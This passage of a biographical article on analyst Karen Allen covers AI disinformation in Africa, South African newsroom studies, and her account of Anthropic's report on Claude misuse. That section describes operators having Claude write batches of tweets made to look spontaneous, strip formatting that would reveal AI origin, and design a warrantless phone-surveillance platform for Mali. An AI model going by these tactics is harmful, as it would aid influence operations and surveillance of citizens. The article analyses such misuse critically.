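In December 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem*, which Allen and Nehring cite. About half of the 78 uses of AI they examined were not meant to deceive. They argued that people could have made something similar to the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. They concluded that the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply, because people share what fits their existing views, and a crude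 fake can do that as well as a good one.

Allen and Nehring concede most of this. They found no European election that AI disinformation had clearly swung. In the weeks before the 2024 European Parliament elections, AI content made up only about 4% to 5% of the disinformation fact-checkers identified. Allen's chapters on Africa give similar evidence, such as the fake Trump endorsement that circulated among people who already agreed with it. She and Nehring write that disinformation can succeed in Africa without AI, and that AI's most important effect so far was probably psychological, through fear and mistrust. Hendrik Sittig of KAS sounds considerably more alarmed in the foreword than Allen and Nehring do in their findings.

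Allen and Nehring disagreed with the sceptics about the future. AI can make disinformation cheaper, faster to produce, more persuasive and better tailored to its audience, and it can run the accounts that spread it. No campaign had yet combined all these advantages, but they thought the worst fears might come true if one did. They cited an experiment in which the cost of a fully automated fake news site fell from $400 in 2023 to $105 in 2024.

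Rwanda is their best evidence for taking this possibility seriously. The network there used AI to produce enough content to drown out criticism, and comparing deepfakes with cheapfakes doesn't account for that use. Kenya's influencers had to pay students to repeat a message, and a language model can do much of that work. One influencer told the ISS that tools such as ChatGPT would "greatly assist" his future campaigns. But the Kenyan market was flourishing before ChatGPT existed. In the cases up to 2024, AI looks more like a way to cut the costs of an existing business than the cause of a new one.

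### Counterfeit journalists

Allen wrote about the impersonation of reporters in the Institute for Security Studies' *AI and Africa's 'counterfeit' journalists*, dated 16 April 2025. Her main example was Percepto International, an Israeli company. Investigators said it had invented a French-Ghanaian investigative journalist, with a website and social media profile, and used her to place smears against local politicians and international organisations in African media. A fake reporter is useful because readers may trust her even if they have no reason to believe the story.

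Her second example, which needed less technology, was Al Jazeera's discovery of "ghost reporters" whose pro-Russian articles appeared in at least 12 African countries under the identities of dead people. An editor who checked whether a contributor existed could stop both kinds of fraud. Allen blamed the lack of guardrails around the technology's use, rather than the technology itself, at a time when newsrooms were losing money and staff.

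In the article, Allen also refers to "the 2002 Iraq war" and links it to the start of round-the-clock news, as her agor.app profile does. The wrong year in the profile therefore probably came from Allen herself.

Allen wrote that the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI according to risk, "may not, and arguably should not" be replicated across Africa. She cited what many see as a lack of data and capacity and unequal access to technology. She and Nehring had viewed the European approach more favourably in the KAS study. They listed the AI Act and the Digital Services Act among the best practices because the two laws together gave a whole continent one set of rules, but they also found enforcement weak.

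The two positions are compatible if African states adopt only the parts they can enforce. Allen wanted technology companies to give African researchers access to online data, as they do in richer countries. European researchers have that access under the Digital Services Act, so her proposal may still require African legislation, though narrower than the AI Act. She also wanted newsrooms to include AI in their training, a subject she pursued in her 2026 newsroom studies. She wanted public campaigns to warn people about counterfeit journalism, as companies warn customers about fake brands.

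## Consultancy and studies of AI in journalism, 2025 to 2026

By 2026 Allen was still a consultant at the ISS, ran a consultancy called Karen Allen International, and was a researcher at Stellenbosch University's Centre for Information Integrity in Africa (CINIA). Her agor.app profile calls her the firm's founder and director but gives no founding date or clients. One client may be the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS), which had published her disinformation study with Nehring. When she presented a new study of South African newsrooms in April 2026, KAS introduced her as the firm's founder and the project's lead researcher, according to its account of the launch, *Navigating risks and rewards* (2026). Stellenbosch was also involved through her co-author, Herman Wasserman, who directs CINIA.

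### AI in South African newsrooms

Allen had argued in 2025 that newsrooms should include AI in their training. *Navigating risks and rewards*, by Allen, Wasserman and Mbekela, examined how South African journalists were already using it. The study combined a survey with qualitative evidence from journalists in print, broadcast and digital media.

Journalists used AI to research, transcribe, summarise and translate, and to draft headlines and social media posts. They had usually started using the tools on their own initiative. Most had little or no formal training, so they taught themselves or learned from colleagues. Most news organisations had no formal AI policy.

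Journalists knew that AI tools invent facts, and many checked the output by hand, which used up some of the time they had saved. How much time they still save must depend on the task. Checking one quotation against a recording is much faster than typing out an hour-long interview, but a reporter who has to confirm every statement in an AI-written background note may save no time.

The tools also struggled with isiZulu, isiXhosa and Sepedi, three of South Africa's official languages. Allen and colleagues therefore wanted developers to build tools for African languages. Allen and Nehring had noted in 2025 that the same weakness may hold back AI disinformation. Better tools would therefore probably help propagandists as well as reporters, though that is a poor reason to go without them.

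Journalists worried that heavy use of AI would make their reporting bland and reduce readers' trust in them. Experienced reporters and editors were especially afraid of job losses and of a decline in basic reporting skills. But journalists also saw uses for AI in data analysis, verification and complex investigations, particularly where newsrooms were short of money.

A survey of this kind is more useful for learning what journalists do with AI and what worries them than for measuring how common each use is. People who use AI a lot, or strongly dislike it, are more likely to answer questions about it, and some may hide uses that their editors would disapprove of. The finding on policies needs particular care because ten respondents from one large broadcaster may all report the same missing policy, and a reporter may not know that a policy exists. KAS's summary of the study gives majorities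 without percentages or a sample size, so "most" is only a rough indication.

Allen and colleagues recommended better language tools, practical training, clear editorial guidelines and stronger ethical rules on accuracy and accountability. Guidelines are the cheapest of these, so a newsroom could write some before it could afford the rest. Allen also called for collaboration across the industry, which could spare small newsrooms from working out their own rules.

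The launch took place in Johannesburg on 10 April 2026. The panel included Phathiswa Magopeni Tshangana of the Press Council of South Africa, Lebogang Mokoena of the media company Arena Holdings and Mamaponya Motsai of Fraycollege of Communications. They discussed skills gaps, accountability and public trust, and mostly assumed that newsrooms would use AI. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung said the findings would inform future training and policy work.

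### How the press covers AI

Journalists with little training in AI also have to report on it. *AI in the media Kenya and South Africa* (2026) examines that reporting. DW Akademie, the training and media development arm of Germany's international broadcaster, Deutsche Welle, produced the 27-page study with CINIA. Allen co-authored it, according to agor.app.

The researchers analysed published stories, grouped them by theme and interviewed journalists. They found that stories often presented AI as either a source of development or a threat, with exploitative technology companies and disinformation as the main dangers. Coverage tended to react to events and to treat AI as a business, security or technology subject. Reporters seldom explored AI's wider effects on society or the geopolitics behind it, and often took the point of view of richer countries.

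They also tended to adopt the optimistic framing of companies that sell AI. DW Akademie attributes this to underdeveloped AI policies in African countries and newsrooms, which leave room for vendors' hype, and to overstretched newsrooms' lack of resources for specialised reporting. The shortage of resources is the more convincing explanation, because a government policy might give reporters a standard for judging a product, but somebody still has to find out whether the product works. Harmful side effects mostly went unreported unless a journalist investigated them, as a reporter named Swart had done with CCTV surveillance.

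Reporters said that editors often resisted stories about AI. The researchers suggest that editors may fear what AI will do to jobs in the media, but this is a guess based on reporters' accounts. An editor with too few staff might turn down the same pitch because it would take a week instead of the day needed for another story.

The finding that AI coverage is compartmentalised depends heavily on how the researchers chose their stories. A search for "artificial intelligence" would find technology and business articles but could miss a report on call-centre workers or refused loans in which AI plays a part without being the main subject, so the search itself would create some of the separation. It is also hard to know whether these faults are particular to Kenya and South Africa without a comparison with coverage elsewhere.

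DW Akademie and CINIA wanted training for African journalists to be based on African conditions, because they thought solutions from newsrooms in the Global North could not simply be imposed. They also suggested that reporters use foreign precedents, such as Australia's regulation of social media, to develop local stories. They asked for more investment in newsrooms. This may matter more than training, because reporters who know how to question a vendor still need time to do it. KAS and DW Akademie both support training for journalists, so they have an interest in recommending it.

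### The African cases in Anthropic's threat report

In October 2026 Allen turned to the use of AI by spies, propagandists and criminals. The American AI company Anthropic had published a report in September on misuse of its model, Claude, and Allen discussed the African cases in the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale*, dated 13 October. She argued that AI not only produced deceptive content but also let people work at scale, for example by writing many social media posts at once or tens of thousands of pieces of malicious code.

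This argument fits Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) fairly well, but Allen misreports several of the cases.

The Kenyan case is the closest to her earlier work. One person had Claude write tweets in batches of 50 and told it to make them look spontaneous. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. The person also used this template to promote Kenyan retail brands. The operation closely resembles the influencer trade that Allen, le Roux and Beti described in 2023, except that Claude did some of the writing.

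Allen writes that the Kenyan operator also used Claude to plan the campaign and choose targets. According to Anthropic, the operator had already decided on the messages and supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags. Anthropic concluded that the tweets had reached no real people and gave the campaign the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to rank influence campaigns from one to six by how far they spread.

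In her account of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Allen quotes Anthropic on how Claude humanised and refined batches of tweets, but the quotation is about the Kenyan case. In the Congolese case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, and concluded that the network changed its politics to suit whoever was paying. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Allen's figure of 318 covers only the articles about DR Congo, less than 4% of the total. These articles mostly supported the Congolese government on mineral deals and its conflict with Rwanda, though Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work. Most of the network's content drew little response from real readers.

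Allen describes a web of fake radio stations in the Central African Republic, but Anthropic describes one real station, Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group created and funded it in 2017, according to the research project All Eyes on Wagner. Allen's error matters because a fake station has to find an audience, while Radio Lengo Songo was already on the air every day. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to produce pro-Russian and anti-French items and told it to remove formatting that would reveal that they were AI-generated. The same person had Claude draft staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Anthropic rated this operation four out of six.

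Allen calls Russia a key foreign player behind such campaigns, which is true in the Central African Republic. But Anthropic linked an operation concerning Sudan, another country on her list of case studies, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its operator managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, using the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation.

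### Surveillance and espionage

Allen says that in Mali the operators used Claude to target and profile opposition figures. Anthropic instead reports that a consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform, Lakana 360, covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can recognise the same voice on different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and match individuals against the national biometric registry. It can also produce a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from that function.

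Claude designed the software but did not analyse the dossiers. The platform, Lakana 360, runs on other AI models installed locally, so Anthropic did not shut it down by banning the consultant's account. It is a stronger example of function creep than any Allen had when she warned of it in 2020.

Allen's figures for a break-in at a North African government technology authority match Anthropic's. The intruders took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. They had stolen a password for the authority's remote-access system and used it to take over the central account server. Allen mentions the case in a discussion of cybercrime, but Anthropic attributes it to suspected Russian state espionage. The group mainly attacked targets in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and Anthropic lists the authority as an exception.

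Justin Hornsby, chief information officer at Alpha Group, told Allen that fully automated attacks had not arrived "quite yet". That is still strictly true, because people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data in the cases Anthropic studied. But some of those operations otherwise ran for hours or days with very little supervision.

The evidence for Allen's argument about scale is much stronger for hacking and surveillance than for propaganda. The consultant in Mali did work that would normally take a team of engineers, and Anthropic describes intruders who completed break-ins within two or three hours and attacked dozens of victims at once. In Kenya and DR Congo, AI increased the number of posts but apparently not the number of readers. State media distributed the propaganda that reached the most people in Anthropic's report. However, some campaigns might have found an audience later,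 since Anthropic disrupted some of them early and cannot see what happens to material once it leaves Claude.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's account of its own product, Claude. The company chose the cases because they were notable and new, so they don't show how common such misuse is, and they cover only people who used Claude. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that it catches offenders. Some of the evidence has outside support. All Eyes on Wagner helped identify the people behind the Central African operation, and a tip from OpenAI, a rival AI company, led to the discovery of the Kenyan one. The details of the Malian platform depend more heavily on Anthropic's own account. Still, Anthropic has little to gain from inventing a mass surveillance system that somebody built with its product and that it cannot switch off.

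### Does AI enable 55% of African cybercrime?

Allen also reports a warning from INTERPOL that AI enabled 55% of all reported cybercrime in Africa. Her account matches INTERPOL's press release of 3 August (INTERPOL, 2026), but the figure probably does not measure crimes.

The 55% figure comes from INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), for which 36 African countries answered a survey. INTERPOL charted how often they had observed AI in cybercrime cases: frequently, occasionally, rarely, never or not sure. The figure is the sum of 47% for "occasionally" and 8% for "frequently". It most likely means that 20 countries saw AI at least occasionally, because the percentages match 17 and 3 of the 36 countries, and "occasionally" can describe how often a country's police encounter AI but not whether a single crime involved it.

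If so, the share of cybercrimes that involve AI could be far below 55%. It could also be higher than the police realise, because INTERPOL found that most frontline officers and investigators had not been trained to recognise AI-made material. The 55% figure is not a count of cases, though Allen's general warning doesn't depend on it.

### Sharing threat intelligence

Allen wanted companies and governments to share more threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods). She wrote that banks and government branches in South Africa might exchange it informally, but that systematic sharing was slow. Private companies had led the creation of an Africa Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, while a state coordination centre promised a decade earlier still did not exist.

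The tips from OpenAI and All Eyes on Wagner are good evidence for her case, because Anthropic acted on information from outside the company. INTERPOL's survey also supports it, as 72% of respondents complained of slow data exchange between agencies. But information is useful only to people who can act on it, and INTERPOL also found that banks could spot suspicious transactions but needed a court order, which often took weeks or months, to freeze accounts or block SIM swaps, in which a criminal takes over a victim's phone number.

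Allen thought a Pentagon boycott of Anthropic might signal that governments and technology companies were reluctant to work together. In *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, Whitehead (2026) reported on 25 September that Kenya, by contrast, had recently agreed to cooperate with the company on responsible AI and research, days after the threat report had named the country.

Cooperation becomes harder when a government or its supporters are behind the misuse. Mali's intelligence service was the customer for Lakana 360. The Kenyan tweets favoured the governing side, and Anthropic thought the campaign was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition, though it found no evidence of government involvement. A company can reasonably tell a government that foreign spies have broken into its identity database, but evidence of election manipulation should also go to independent researchers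 and journalists, because the authorities may have reasons to ignore it.
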